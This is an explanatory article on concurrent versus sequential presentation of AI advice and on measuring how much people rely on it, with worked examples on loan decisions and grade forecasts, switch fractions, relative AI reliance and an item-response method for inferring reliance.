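# Concurrent and sequential AI advice, and how to analyse reliance in each

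## When the person sees the AI's advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to diagnose patients, banks to assess credit, and courts to assess defendants. Whoever designs the process must decide whether the person sees the AI's advice together with the case or only after giving their own answer. This choice may change how people use the advice, and it determines what analysts can later learn about that use.

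Wang, Ni and colleagues tested both orders on the same task in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*. Their 59 participants, all trainee teachers, each forecast the final grades of 25 students. They had eight facts about each student, including the parents' education, weekly study time, absences, past failures and grades from the first two terms. A random forest (a statistical model that combines many decision trees) made its own forecasts. Twenty-nine trainees saw the model's forecast before making theirs. The other thirty made a forecast first, then saw the model's and could revise their own.

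Take one student, with invented figures. The model forecasts a grade of 14. A trainee in the first group looks at the facts and the 14 together and enters 14. A trainee in the second group enters 11, sees the 14, and changes the forecast to 14. This is what remains on record:

| | Advice shown with the case | Advice shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee's first forecast | none | 11 |
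| Model's forecast | 14 | 14 |
| Trainee's final forecast | 14 | 14 |

The final forecasts are identical, but only the right-hand column shows that the trainee changed the forecast by three points after seeing the model's figure. In the left-hand column, the trainee may have taken the 14 from the model or may have reached it without the model's help.

### The two paradigms and their other names

Researchers call the left-hand arrangement the concurrent paradigm and the right-hand one the sequential paradigm. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) defines concurrent advice as advice shown as soon as the person sees the problem, and sequential advice as advice shown only after the person has made an independent decision, which they may then update. These definitions depend only on when the advice appears, so they apply whether it is a bare label, a probability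 or a page of explanation.

The terms for concurrent and sequential advice vary across literatures. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calls them AI-first and human-first workflows. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), which classifies the forms of AI assistance in studies from 2018 to 2021, uses "immediate assistance" for advice that comes with the case. In radiology, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan is called a concurrent reader if the marks are there from the start, and a second reader if the radiologist goes through the scan unaided before turning them on.

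These names differ slightly in meaning, and "human-first" is the loosest. Le and colleagues apply it to a family of designs called cognitive forcing, which aim to make people think before they take advice. One of these is the sequential paradigm proper, in which the person answers, sees the prediction and then updates their answer. But the family also includes a 30-second wait before the recommendation appears, a recommendation that appears only on request, and an explanation with no recommendation at all. None of these three requires the person to record an answer first. Steyvers and Kumar list on-demand and delayed advice as separate paradigms, though they regard on-demand advice as a variation of the sequential kind because it encourages an initial judgement. It may well do so, but a person who asks for the AI's answer straight away still records only one judgement, just as they would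 if the answer had been on the screen from the start.

### The judge and the adviser

The sequential design is older than AI advice. It comes from the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) brought into psychology in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), they did so because earlier research on individuals, and on groups whose members all had the same role, explained little about how a person combines someone else's opinion with their own. Medical, legal and financial advice fits neither case, because one person is responsible for the decision and the other only advises.

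In the usual experiment, a participant called the judge forms an opinion independently, receives the opinion of one or more advisers, and then gives a final answer. The judge is free to ignore the advice. Because the judge answers twice, the researcher can calculate how far the judge's answer moved towards the adviser's and express this as a percentage weight, as *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* explains.

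Treffenstädt complains that many of these experiments hardly involved an adviser, because the judge received computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier participants. That is a defect for studying how advisers feel about being ignored, but it also made it easy to replace the adviser with an AI. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a seven-item profile of a person, predicts whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and states a confidence level. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and gives a second prediction and confidence level. Apart from the source of the advice, this is a judge-advisor experiment, and Tsuchiya and Baba present it as one.

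Psychologists have also studied human advice given before people form an opinion. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared this "dependent" sequence with an "independent-then-revise" sequence, in which participants made their own estimate before seeing the advice. In all five studies, participants in the dependent sequence adjusted away from the advice, and fewer of their estimates ended up near it than in the independent-then-revise group. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, participants who judged first were also more accurate, although both sequences led to more accurate estimates than having no advice. These results may not carry over to AI recommendations, but they show that advice seen first does not always draw people towards it.

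### Studied in one order, deployed in the other

Researchers favour the sequential order because it lets them count changes of decision, as in the trainee's record. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people follow an AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used the sequential order and four the concurrent one, so at least two used both. They attribute the imbalance to the measures, most of which need an initial human decision as an input.

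That count probably overstates how common the sequential order is in the field as a whole. The review included only papers that measured appropriate reliance and excluded those that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, so an experiment without a first answer was unlikely to be included. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes most research on AI-assisted decisions as a single exchange, with no first answer from the user, in which the AI gives a prediction and the user accepts or overrides it.

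Many working systems show the recommendation at once because it saves a step. Twenty-five forecasts take 25 entries in the concurrent order and 50 in the sequential order, with a pause between each pair. Le and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that people decide faster and feel more confident when the recommendation comes first. A bank that bought a scoring tool to get through loan files sooner probably doesn't want staff to write down an opinion before they see the tool's output. The claim that many systems show the recommendation at once is based on observation, not a survey, and how common the practice is will differ between trades.

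An assessor often has to study a concurrent process with methods made for sequential ones. Borrowing figures from sequential experiments means assuming that people treat advice the same way in both orders, which is in doubt. The choice of participants is another concern, since 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices. Asking staff for a first answer for a month would produce the missing record, but it would also change the process, because a trainee who has just written 11 has thought about the student and now has a number of their own to defend. Concurrent reliance therefore needs its own analysis, which leaves the process as it is and uses other evidence to estimate what people would have answered alone. One source of that evidence is cases that the same people judge with the AI turned off.

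### What people do with the advice

The terms for when a person sees the AI's advice sound alike, and papers do not always distinguish between them. The examples here continue with the trainee and the model's forecast of 14.

- Agreement means that the final decision matches the recommendation, for whatever reason: the trainee's final forecast is 14. Some papers call this adherence.
- Overriding means that the final decision differs from the recommendation: the trainee enters 11 with the 14 in plain view.
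- Switching means giving up one's own differing judgement for the recommendation: the trainee has written 11, sees the 14 and enters 14.
- Reliance is the extent to which the recommendation determines the final decision, as distinct from merely matching it: a trainee who would have written 11 without the model and writes 14 with it has relied on it.
- Overreliance means following a recommendation that is wrong: the trainee takes the 14 and the student finishes with 11.
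- Underreliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right: the trainee keeps the 11 and the student finishes with 14.
- Anchoring is the pull of whatever judgement a person sees or states first on the judgements that follow: after seeing the 14, the trainee weighs up 13 and 15 but never considers 9.
- Automation bias, as *Annie, Are You Okay?* defines it, is reliance on automated recommendations without adequate scrutiny: the trainee copies the model's figure for all 25 students and never looks at their absences.

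Overreliance and automation bias overlap but differ. Overreliance requires the recommendation to be wrong, whereas automation bias describes how the person reached the decision. The trainee who copies every recommendation shows automation bias even on the students for whom the model is right.

Reliance also differs from trust. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Wang and colleagues asked their trainees after every forecast how much they trusted the AI's prediction, but that rating does not measure whether the prediction changed the trainee's forecast.

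Anchoring can occur in both paradigms, though people often use the word as if it applied only to advice that comes first. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the standard demonstration. A speaker asks half an audience whether Elvis was older or younger than 45 when he died, asks the other half the same about 75, and then asks everyone for his age at death. The people who heard 45 tend to give lower ages. The anchor is the AI's recommendation in the concurrent paradigm and the person's own first answer in the sequential one. Participants in judge-advisor experiments tend to give advice less weight than it deserves, and some earlier researchers blamed anchoring on the first answer. Treffenstädt reports that studies able to compare the explanations found more support for two others: judges know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's,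 and they wrongly believe their own opinion is better.

A final decision close to the AI's is also weak evidence of harmful anchoring. The 45 in the Elvis question is arbitrary, but a forecast from a reasonably accurate model is evidence about the student, so a trainee who moves towards it may be reasoning well.

### Telling which order a process follows

Advice is sequential if the person recorded a judgement before seeing it, in a form they could not change afterwards, and concurrent if they did not. The wording of a manual or the name of an experimental condition does not establish which it is.

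An experiment by Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, shows that a study's labels can be a poor guide to when people see the advice. They gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers and made ChatGPT available to some of them. Participants in the "sequential" group could answer alone before answering with ChatGPT, but they could also skip the first answer, because Hussein Keke and colleagues wanted a nudge that people could easily avoid. Those who skipped it left only one judgement on record. Participants in the "concurrent" group saw ChatGPT's answer only if they clicked on a prepared prompt. The 41 people in that group used 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 of them never saw any advice. Analysing reliance in data like these therefore requires classifying each answer individually.

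The same mismatch occurs in workplaces, where it is less well documented. If a hospital's AI displays its finding in a panel beside the image, the process is concurrent, even if doctors are instructed to form their own view first. Some doctors may look away from the panel until they have made up their minds, which may improve their judgement, but nobody can find out afterwards what they thought before seeing the advice. A lender's process is sequential, even if its manual doesn't specify the order, when the software hides the score until the loan officer has saved a provisional decision.

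An interface can reveal the AI's advice too early in ways that are easy to miss. A list of cases sorted by the AI's risk score, or a red flag next to a name, shows much of the recommendation before the person has opened the file, so their first answer is no longer independent. Even when the first answer is independent, a form that keeps only the latest value overwrites it with the final decision, leaving the same kind of record as concurrent advice would.

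The most direct check is to compare when the person saved the first answer with when the recommendation appeared on the screen. One can analyse a case as sequential only if the answer came first. Sitting beside a few users also helps, because people in a hurry learn to type any plausible value to get to the advice. A first answer entered two seconds after the case opened will pass the time-stamp check even though it doesn't reflect the person's judgement.

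## Measuring reliance when a first answer is recorded

An assessor who has confirmed that the first answer came before the advice can measure how far the person then moved towards the recommendation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the person's first answer and, if possible, how confident they are in it.
2. Show the AI's recommendation.
3. Record the final decision and the new confidence rating in separate fields, so that the first answer survives.
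4. Sort the cases by whether the first answer matched the recommendation and by which of the two was right.
5. Count the cases in each group and compute the measures.

The fourth step requires the true answer, which in some processes is never known. A bank, for example, does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Weight of advice and the switch fraction can be calculated without the true answer because they measure only how people changed their answers. Checking whether people changed their answers in the right cases does require it, and may mean running the exercise on past cases whose outcomes are known.

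### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, researchers usually express the movement as weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final decision − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A trainee teacher who forecasts a grade of 11, sees the model's forecast of 14 and then enters 14 has a weight of 3/3, or 1. Entering 12 gives 1/3, and staying at 11 gives 0. A trainee who reacts against the model and drops to 10 gets −1/3, and one who overshoots to 15 gets 4/3. If the first forecast was already 14, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

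Even when the formula works, a small gap between the first answer and the advice makes the weight very sensitive to small changes in the final answer. With whole-number grades, a trainee who starts one point from the advice will usually score 0 or 1, and a one-point move away from the advice scores −1. A handful of these cases can distort an average. The average also hides how people use the advice, since a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a trainee who always goes halfway or from one who copies half the forecasts and ignores the rest. The individual weights are therefore worth plotting before averaging them.

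Raees and Papangelis define the measure with absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether a trainee moved toward the advice or away from it. A trainee who answers 11, sees the advice of 14 and drops to 8 gets a score of 1, the same score as one who moves to 14. If the sign is kept, the trainee who drops to 8 gets −1 instead.

Advice can have a high weight and still make a prediction less accurate. If the student finishes with 12, the trainee who changed the prediction from 11 to 14 has increased the error from one point to two.

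### A hundred yes/no cases

A person can only keep or switch a yes/no answer, so the analyst counts switches. Suppose a loan officer looks at 100 past loans and says whether each borrower repaid. For each loan, the officer gives a first answer, sees the AI's prediction and then gives a final answer. In this example, the figures are invented and the officer never changes an answer that matches the AI's prediction.

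| Before the advice | Cases | Switches to the AI's answer | Final decisions that are right | Final decisions that match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | none possible | 60 | 60 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither right | 10 | none possible | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 78 | 86 |

With only two possible answers, an officer and an AI that are both wrong have given the same answer, so they initially agree in 70 of the 100 cases and disagree in 30. Alone, the officer is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%. The officer's final decisions are right in 78%.

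The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer:

Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / cases in which first answer and advice differ = 16/30 = 0.53

Final agreement, at 86%, makes the officer look far more dependent on the AI because 70 of those 86 decisions already matched the recommendation before the officer saw it. The same thing happens with real participants. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave people advice from a single AI on three prediction tasks, average agreement stayed between 0.80 and 0.86, so it showed little of the difference between the tasks. The switch fraction was 0.54 for predicting income, 0.43 for predicting whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again, and 0.33 for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend.

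### Switching in the right cases

The switch fraction also doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. The officer's 16 switches in 30 disagreements could all have been among the 20 cases where only the AI was right, which would make final accuracy 86%. Or six could have been good and ten bad, which would make it 66%. In both scenarios, the switch fraction is 16/30 and final agreement is 86%.

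Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that keep these cases apart:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases in which only the AI was right = 12/20 = 0.6

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / cases in which only the person was right = 6/10 = 0.6

Papers often abbreviate them to RAIR and RSR. A person who always recognised which answer was right would score 1 on both.

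Earlier researchers often measured how frequently people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, without recording a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues object that this mixes good judgement with coincidence. The loan officer ends up with the AI's answer in 72 of the 80 cases where the AI was right, or 90%, but had already got 60 of them right alone. In the other 20 cases, where right advice could have corrected a mistake, the officer switched to the AI's answer in 12.

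The denominators are easy to get wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes the denominator of relative AI reliance as "overall correct AI advice". Read literally, that means all 80 cases in which the AI was right, which would give a rate of 12/80, or 0.15. But the paper includes only cases in which the first answer was wrong, so the correct rate is still 12/20, or 0.60.

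The sum of the two rates also shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. In a yes/no task, someone who switched in 60% of disagreements, regardless of the case, would have a relative AI reliance of about 0.6 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.4. Blind switching at any frequency gives a sum of about 1. The loan officer's rates add up to 1.2, because the officer switched to right advice 60% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time. With one AI, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants averaged 0.59 and 0.49 on the income task, so they switched to wrong advice nearly as often as to right advice. On the dating task they averaged 0.42 and 0.56, which is no better than blind switching. These averages come from about 30 people per task, who varied a great deal, so a sum a few hundredths above or below 1 means little.

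A change to the advice can raise one rate and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways of explaining a recommendation. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on the case's features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. However, the two comparisons have different baselines, and each effect could be anywhere from about 1% to over 20%.

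Von Felten and colleagues found that people shifted away from the AI when its training data were unbalanced. They asked 46 people to decide from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two models. One model was trained on balanced data and the other on data with far too many dengue cases. Average relative self-reliance was 0.75 with the unbalanced model and 0.58 with the balanced one, while relative AI reliance was 0.12 and 0.55. People who had grown wary of the unbalanced model were better at keeping their own right answers, but they also rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

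Tasks with three or more options, like this one, need an extra group in the table. If the patient has a cold, the person may first say influenza and the AI dengue. Both are wrong and they disagree, so the case counts towards the switch fraction but towards neither of the two rates. The person may also change their answer to "cold", which neither had suggested. When the first answer and the advice agree, Schemmer and colleagues leave out final decisions that differ from them, because they consider a right answer reached that way a matter of collaboration more than reliance.

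### Cases where the person and the AI already agree

The loan officer's first answer matches the recommendation in 70 of the 100 cases, and the switch fraction and the two rates exclude these cases. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because, when the first answer, the advice and the final decision are all the same, there is no objective way to tell which the person relied on. The officer may have been certain from the start, or may have been about to reread the file when the AI's answer settled the doubt.

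The second possibility matters most in the ten cases where both the officer and the AI were wrong. The officer might have caught the mistake by looking at the file again, but the AI's agreement may have kept them from looking. The recorded answers don't reveal this, because the officer's first and final answers are the same.

Confidence ratings can capture some of the reliance that agreement and switching miss. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) measures confidence change, which is the person's confidence in the final decision minus their confidence in the first answer, and recommends it as a more nuanced measure of reliance than either. It argues that a recommendation that matches the first answer should not raise confidence wildly, especially when the final decision is wrong. If the loan officer goes from 60% sure to 95% sure of a wrong answer, the decision is unchanged, but the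 officer is less likely to ask a colleague.

To detect this, an analyst has to report confidence separately for cases where the AI agreed or disagreed with the person's first answer, and for right and wrong advice. In Tsuchiya and Baba's dating task, participants' average confidence rose from 3.50 to 3.81 on a scale from 0 to 6 after advice from one AI. That average covers all 50 cases, so it does not show whether the increase came from cases where the AI agreed with them. Confidence is also self-reported, and a person can rely on an AI's agreement without feeling surer.

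### How few cases the rates depend on

The loan officer judged 100 cases, but relative AI reliance is calculated from only 20 of them and relative self-reliance from only ten. If the cases are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.39 to 0.78 for relative AI reliance and about 0.31 to 0.83 for relative self-reliance. An assessor could not tell from these data whether the officer was good or bad at resisting wrong advice. Narrowing the interval for relative self-reliance to about 0.1 on either side would take about 90 cases in which only the officer was right, and so about 900 cases in all.

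Published experiments also have few trials with initial disagreement. *Why not both?* (2023), a study of explanations and uncertainty estimates, reports that keeping only those trials greatly reduced its statistical power, and that its tests then found no significant differences. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, the averages imply that each participant disagreed with the AI in roughly 15 of 50 cases. The AI was right 70% of the time and participants about 64%, so the participant alone would be right in only about six of those 15 cases. One different choice among those six would change that person's relative self-reliance by about 0.17.

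Pooling everyone's cases helps, but it can give a different result from averaging each person's rate. If one officer has one relevant case and keeps the right answer, and another has nine and keeps it in two, the pooled rate is 3/10, while the average of the two rates is 0.61. Researchers should report which method they used and how they handled people with no relevant cases.

An experimenter can also choose cases that produce more of the rare outcomes. Von Felten and colleagues drew 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each of their models to have enough of both to compute the rates. Their participants therefore saw an AI that was right half the time, although the balanced model was right on 82% of its test data and the lopsided one on 73%. This is a sensible way to compare two models in an experiment, but a poor way to find out how much staff will rely on a tool that is usually right,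 because people may learn to distrust an AI that they see make so many mistakes.

### The first answer is not a perfect baseline

All these measures treat the first answer as what the person would have decided without the AI. This assumption becomes less safe the longer someone works with the AI. In the disease experiment, participants using the lopsided model chose dengue more and more often as the trials went on, even before they had seen the advice for each case. They had apparently learned to answer as the model did. People who have learned this will disagree with the AI less often, so its influence shifts to cases where their first answer already matches the advice, and the measures cannot detect it there. Comparing early first answers with later ones, or with answers from staff who have never used the tool, would help to reveal this change.

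Asking for a first answer may also change the final decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) lists this step among the techniques that earlier researchers used to reduce overreliance.

A switch may also have causes other than the advice. People sometimes change their minds when they answer the same question twice, and in a yes/no task, any change from an answer the AI disagreed with looks like acceptance of its advice. A comparison group that answers twice without seeing a recommendation would show how many switches to expect without advice.

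### Comparing results across studies

The 22 papers reviewed by Raees and Papangelis measure reliance in varied ways. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report overreliance and eight report underreliance. Ten use relative AI reliance and nine use relative self-reliance. Eight report agreement. Eight also report the switch fraction according to the review's text, but its table of measures lists only seven. Five report accuracy in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, which for the loan officer would be 18/30. Only one uses weight of advice, which is unsurprising because nearly all the tasks asked people to choose between fixed options.

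The larger problem is that the papers fall into two groups, those that report overreliance and those that report relative AI reliance. Only two of the 22 papers in the review's list of measures report both, so readers usually have no common figure for comparing findings between the groups.

Nor does the same name guarantee the same measure. Here is the loan officer's overreliance calculated in four ways:

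| What counts as overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 14/20 | 0.70 |
| Switches to wrong advice, out of cases where wrong advice contradicted the first answer | 4/10 | 0.40 |
| Right first answers changed to wrong ones, out of all initial disagreements | 4/30 | 0.13 |
| Right first answers changed to wrong ones, out of all cases | 4/100 | 0.04 |

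The first row uses the plain meaning of following a wrong recommendation, so it includes the ten cases that the officer would have got wrong anyway. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* uses the second, which it calls "switch to incorrect recommendations". The third is the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, although their text describes overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, which is closer to the first. The fourth follows *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), in which people judged whether a machine translation was good enough to share. It defines overreliance as the proportion of cases in which feedback turned a correct decision into an incorrect one. The same set of decisions makes the officer look badly overreliant or hardly overreliant at all, depending on the definition.

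"Appropriate reliance" is just as ambiguous. *Should I Share this Translation?* applies the term to every case in which a person corrects a wrong first decision or keeps a right one. For the loan officer that is 12 + 66 cases, or 78%, which is the same as final accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports "corrective overriding" of 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them in trials where the advice was wrong. The loan officer overrode wrong advice in six of 20 cases, or 30%, yet has a relative self-reliance of 60%. The 40.0% therefore should not be compared with another paper's relative self-reliance.

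Definitions of switching also vary. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies in transcripts, counts a switch only when a participant's own guess differs from the AI's and they submit the AI's instead. It mentions a more lenient definition that would also include submitting the AI's guess when the two guesses were identical. The lenient definition would count some cases of agreement as reliance, which recording a first answer was supposed to prevent.

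Some papers that report overreliance and underreliance did not collect a first answer in every experiment. In the first experiment of *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), participants saw a film review together with the AI's verdict on it and then made their decision. Raees and Papangelis still list the paper among those with a multi-stage process, so not all of the 20 papers they count as sequential collected a first answer for every case.

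An assessor can avoid most of these disputes by publishing the raw counts. A yes/no task has eight combinations of right and wrong for the first answer, the advice and the final decision. From those eight counts, another analyst can compute the switch fraction, either rate or any of the four versions of overreliance, and see how many cases each is based on.

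## Inferring reliance when the advice comes with the case

Suppose the bank in the 100-loan example shows its officer the AI's prediction from the start. The officer makes the same final decisions as before, but nobody records any first answers. The bank can still count 86 decisions that match the AI's prediction. It can no longer tell that the officer would have matched the prediction in 70 of those cases without seeing it. Officers with very different habits could leave the same record:

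| Matches the officer would have made alone | Switches to the AI's answer | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 0 of 14 disagreements | 86% |
| 70 | 16 of 30 disagreements | 86% |
| 50 | 36 of 50 disagreements | 86% |

The officer in the top row takes nothing from the AI, while the one in the bottom row gives up 72% of their differing judgements. The general relation is:

Agreement = share that would have matched anyway + share that would have differed × switch fraction

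A sequential process records every term on the right-hand side, but a concurrent process records only their total, the agreement rate, which leaves two unknowns to infer from one number. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, call this a "fundamental ambiguity" in concurrent data. Collecting more cases, even ten thousand loans, would make the agreement rate more precise but wouldn't show how it divides into those terms.

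Sorting the cases by whether the advice was right doesn't remove the coincidental matches that Schemmer and colleagues object to either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* sorts trials this way and reports that the share of all trials in which people followed right advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0% between two of its conditions. If similar people see the same cases and recommendations in two conditions, they would have done about equally well alone, so a gap like this is evidence that one presentation moved more decisions than the other. But each percentage still includes an unknown number of coincidental matches.

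### Trust ratings and accuracy gains

An assessor might ask people how much they rely on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. Even that figure overstates how well the ratings measure reliance, because it is based on agreement with the AI, and people can agree with the AI without relying on it.

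Another option is to compare accuracy with and without the AI. This comparison is useful in itself, but the gain depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the person's reliance. For example, someone might be right 70% of the time alone on a yes/no task and switch to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, whichever side is right. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, the gain is the switch fraction multiplied by the difference between their accuracies. With the same reliance in each case, an AI that is right 90% of the time raises this person's accuracy by ten points, one that is right 70% of the time leaves it unchanged, and one that is right 50% of the time lowers it by ten points.

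Reliance can also change while accuracy stays the same. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) tested explanations that showed predicted outcomes. Participants who saw them overrode 29.1% of the AI's wrong recommendations, against an average of 35.1% over all three conditions. They also followed 83.8% of its right ones, against an average of 81.6%. The extra mistakes and extra right answers roughly cancelled out, and the experiment found no effect on accuracy.

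### Filling in the missing answers

What the assessor lacks is the answer each person would have given without the advice. Switching the AI off for some cases provides evidence about it. In the simplest version, the assessor compares how often people match the AI's recommendation when they can see it and when they can't:

Estimated switch fraction = (agreement with advice shown − agreement with advice hidden) / (1 − agreement with advice hidden)

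If the loan officer matches 86% of the predictions shown and 70% of those hidden, the estimate is 16/30, the same as the switch fraction from the sequential record. But the officer can't judge the same loan twice with a fresh mind, so some loans must come with the prediction and others without it, and one set may be harder.

Tejeda and colleagues deal with this by combining each person's unaided answers to some cases with other people's unaided answers to the rest. The method has four steps:

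1. Switch the AI off for a random share of each person's cases, so that every case goes to some people with advice and to others without it.
2. Use the unaided answers to estimate each person's skill and each case's difficulty.
3. Calculate from these the chance, θ, that a particular person would have got a particular case right alone.
4. Find the switching probability, α, that best explains the final decisions people made with the advice in view.

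The second and third steps use an item-response model, a technique that examiners use to score tests in which candidates answer different questions. The version here is:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

The letter a stands for the person's ability, d for the case's difficulty, and s for the case's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates able people from less able ones. If a and s are both 1, θ is 0.73 when d is 0 and 0.27 when d is 2. The model can estimate an officer's θ for a loan the officer has never judged unaided, provided that enough colleagues have.

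The fourth step needs a rule for how people respond to advice. Tejeda and colleagues assume that each person first forms a judgement independently of the AI. If that judgement matches the AI's recommendation, the person keeps it. If it differs, the person switches to the recommendation with probability α and otherwise keeps their own answer.

### Solving for the switching probability

When the advice is right, a person can end up agreeing with it in two ways. They would have been right alone, which has probability θ, or they would have been wrong and switched, which has probability (1 − θ)α:

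Agreement with right advice = θ + (1 − θ)α

Rearranging this gives α:

α = (agreement with right advice − θ) / (1 − θ)

Suppose two people each agree with right advice 80% of the time. The first would have been right in 80% of those cases without the AI, so α is 0 and the AI made no difference to their answers. The second would have been right in only 50%, so α is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which means they switched to the advice in six out of ten cases where their own answer would have differed.

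Wrong advice takes more work because there can be several wrong answers. Let L be the number of possible labels. Tejeda and colleagues assume that a person who is wrong picks each of the L − 1 wrong labels equally often, so the chance of picking any particular one alone is:

q = (1 − θ) / (L − 1)

A person who sees wrong advice can finish on the AI's label, on the true label or on one of the L − 2 remaining wrong labels. They finish on the AI's label if they would have chosen it anyway or if they chose something else and switched. They finish on any other label only if they chose it alone and then didn't switch. With 16 labels, θ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, q is 0.4/15, or about 0.027, and the probabilities are:

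| Final answer when the advice is wrong | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's wrong label | q + (1 − q)α | 0.513 |
| The true label | θ(1 − α) | 0.300 |
| One of the other wrong labels | (L − 2)q(1 − α) | 0.187 |
| Total | 1 | 1.000 |

The probabilities always sum to 1. The true label and the other wrong labels have a combined probability of 1 − q before the advice, and the advice multiplies it by 1 − α. Adding the first row gives q + (1 − q)α + (1 − q)(1 − α) = 1.

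The equation printed in the paper omits the second row, where a person chooses the true label against wrong advice. Without it, the probabilities in the example add up to only 0.70. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since participants must often have given right answers against wrong advice, and a model that gave such answers zero probability could not have fitted the data. Anyone reusing the method should still check the equation against the code that Tejeda and colleagues have released.

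The loan example shows why the model needs a separate θ for each case. The officer agrees with 72 of the 80 right predictions (90%) and would have been right alone in 60 of them (75%). That gives α = 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, which is the officer's relative AI reliance. The officer also agrees with 14 of the 20 wrong predictions (70%) and would have given the same wrong answer alone in half of the 20 cases. That gives α = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is 1 minus the officer's relative self-reliance. An analyst who used the officer's overall accuracy of 70% for every loan would get 0.67 and 0.57 instead, and would conclude that the officer could hardly tell right advice from wrong.

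The error arises because loans that are hard for the officer tend to be hard for the AI too. Tejeda and colleagues found a similar overlap in their experiment, where participants' confidence before seeing the advice correlated with the AI's confidence on the same images (0.28, 0.43 and 0.47 for the three AI models).

### Letting reliance vary with confidence

Tejeda and colleagues let α depend on how confident the person was, how confident the AI was and which AI it was, because a single α for each person would imply that the person treats all advice alike. The researchers had to estimate the person's confidence, since someone who sees the advice from the start never reports how confident they were without it. They assumed that people tend to be more confident on cases they are more likely to get right, with some random noise, and used the unaided trials to estimate each person's cutoffs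 between low, medium and high confidence.

Each participant has 12 switching probabilities, one for each combination of the person's three levels and the AI's four. A participant who makes 192 assisted decisions provides an average of 16 per probability, and fewer in which their own answer would have differed from the AI's. The model therefore treats participants as members of a population and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. This makes individual estimates more stable, but it also makes unusual participants look more typical than they are.

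Medium confidence ratings were rare, so Tejeda and colleagues also required the estimates for the three levels of participant confidence to run in order. This constraint produces part of the tidy relationship between confidence and switching in their results. It doesn't determine how large the differences are, and it doesn't apply to the AI's confidence.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead describes reliance with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one response. Each person has separate rates for taking right and wrong advice, which for the loan officer are the 0.6 and 0.4 above. In Tejeda and colleagues' model, the person responds only to what they can perceive, so α does not depend directly on whether the advice is right. People can still take more right advice than wrong, but only because confidence is a clue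 to which is which. The model does not include other clues, such as an obvious blunder in the AI's explanation that leads the officer to reject its advice on a loan.

### The experiment

Tejeda and colleagues tested the method on 256 photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as chairs, trucks and bears, which they distorted with eight levels of visual noise. Nearly everyone could name the object at the lowest level, but people did little better than guessing at the highest.

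The AI advice came from three classifiers, which were versions of the image-recognition network VGG-19 trained on noisy images for different lengths of time. On average, classifier A was less accurate than people, classifier B was about as accurate and classifier C was more accurate. Each participant worked with one classifier and was told nothing about its accuracy. The screen showed the 16 categories in a grid, with darker shading for those to which the classifier gave a higher probability.

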